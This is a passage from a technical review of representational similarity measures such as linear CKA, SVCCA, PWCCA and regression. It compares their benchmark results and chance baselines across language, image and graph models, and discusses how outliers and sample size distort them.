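| Shortcuts | 0.43, 0.32, 0.99 | 0.93, 0.36, 0.55 | 0.43, 0.33, 1.00 | 0.61, 0.46, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.38, 1.00 |
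| Augmentation | 0.57, 0.35, 0.90 | 0.67, 0.61, 0.40 | 0.53, 0.30, 0.93 | 0.81, 0.40, 0.94 | 0.75, 0.61, 0.90 |
| Layer order | 1.00, 1.00, 0.11 | 0.44, 0.64, 0.20 | 1.00, 0.92, 0.88 | 1.00, 0.90, 0.55 | 0.89, 0.96, 0.87 |

With three groups of five models, 30 of the 105 pairs come from the same group, so a random score would get about 0.29 on the group tests. PWCCA's results for BERT on random labels and shortcuts are therefore close to chance.

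Sample size probably explains much of this. The BERT column uses the validation set of SST-2, which has only 872 sentences from film reviews, while BERT has 768 neurons per layer. The chance baseline for R²_CCA and in-sample regression is therefore 0.88, and at least 665 of the 768 canonical correlations must be 1, whatever the models have learned. SVCCA, which keeps fewer directions, did much better than PWCCA on three of the first four tests for BERT. SmolLM2, the largest language model in the benchmark, has 2,048 neurons per layer, so R²_CCA could not distinguish any models on these sentences.

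*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) avoids this inflation for regression by averaging scores on held-out inputs over five splits.

PWCCA and the eigenspace overlap score barely separated graph models trained with different shares of shortcuts, while linear CKA separated them perfectly. Sample size does not explain these results, because the baseline is only 0.03 with 256 neurons and 10,000 inputs. On ResNet18, PWCCA, eigenspace overlap and regression all did about as well as linear CKA in the shortcut and augmentation tests.

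PWCCA's result of 0.11 for layer order in ResNet18 may be due to the preprocessing. The researchers averaged the activations down to a 7 × 7 grid. For scores that need more inputs than neurons, they then treated positions as inputs and kept only every 49th row. They describe this step as suboptimal.

Across all tests, models and datasets, linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The best score for images was the overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours in the two layers. As a group, CCA-based scores did worse than alignment scores, which include regression. No score did well everywhere, and Klabunde and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose one to suit their task.

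### Where linear CKA fails

Linear CKA's sensitivity to strong directions helps it match layers, but it also lets a few outliers distort its score. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* compared a set of activations with a copy in which 2% of the inputs were moved far away in random directions. CKA fell almost to zero as the shift grew, even though the other 98% of inputs were unchanged. This happened both on synthetic data and on 10,000 activations from a Vision Transformer. SVCCA and PWCCA also declined, but much less.

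Without truncation, there is a limit to how much outliers can lower R²_CCA. If k rows of X change, the difference between the old and new matrices has rank at most k. At least p₁ − k independent sets of weights then give the same weighted sums as before, so at least p₁ − k canonical correlations remain exactly 1. The synthetic data had 1,000 inputs and 50 dimensions, so changing 2% of the inputs changes 20 rows and leaves R²_CCA at 30/50 = 0.6 or higher, however extreme the outliers are. Linear CKA has no such limit, because a few very large rows can dominate XXᵀ.

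The same paper constructs a case where CKA is too high. The inputs form two distant clusters, and shuffling the points within one cluster destroys its internal structure. As the distance between the clusters grows, CKA between the original and shuffled versions approaches 1, because almost all the variance lies between the clusters. R²_CCA would give the direction that separates the clusters no more weight than any other. If a layer had ten dimensions and the shuffling preserved only that direction, then with many inputs R²_CCA would be about 0.1.

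Linear CKA can also mis-rank real models. The researchers compared image and label embeddings in three sizes of CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. CKA fell between the medium and the large model, where the number of dimensions rises from 512 to 768. Yet accuracy at classifying images by comparing them with labels rose with model size, from 63.3% to 68.1% to 75.4%, and one would expect the two kinds of embedding to become more alike as accuracy rises. The paper gives no SVCCA or PWCCA results for this comparison because both were numerically unstable, so it doesn't show that CCA would do better.

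CKA's chance baseline shifts, as do those of the CCA-based scores. In the paper's simulations, CKA, SVCCA and PWCCA each covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 on independent data. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that calibration by shuffling removes most of the increase in CKA and SVCCA scores between vision and language models as the models get larger. It shows that larger models still agree more on which inputs are related, both among near neighbours and across the whole dataset, but that this trend weakens when the distances must also match.

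The choice between CKA and SVCCA can also change a study's conclusion. *Erased, but Not Gone* examines unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of selected training data from a trained model. The natural reference is a model retrained without that data. Unlearned models scored as more similar to the retrained model under SVCCA than under CKA, so a researcher who used only SVCCA would be more likely to judge the unlearning a success.

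### Which tests favour which score

Linear CKA tends to do best when the networks start from different random weights and the differences of interest affect their strongest directions. Matching layers in convolutional networks is the clearest case. Linear CKA does poorly when the relevant change is in weak directions, as when components are deleted, or when a few inputs or one large gap between clusters account for most of the variance.

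CCA-based scores work best when the layers have a common origin, such as successive layers of one network or copies of one model with different fine-tuning, because even their weak directions can correspond. The Transformer encoders are an exception, since R²_CCA matched their sublayers well even though they had different starting weights. They also had equal widths and many more tokens than neurons. Most of the tests that CCA failed did not meet these conditions.

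Regression did better than the CCA-based scores on convolutional networks but worse on Transformers. Ding and colleagues did not test it. ReSi included it, but for BERT on film reviews the chance baseline was so high that the result reveals little about regression. A benchmark that compares held-out regression with R²_CCA on layers of equal width, with at least twenty inputs per neuron, would separate the merits of the two scores from the effects of sample size.
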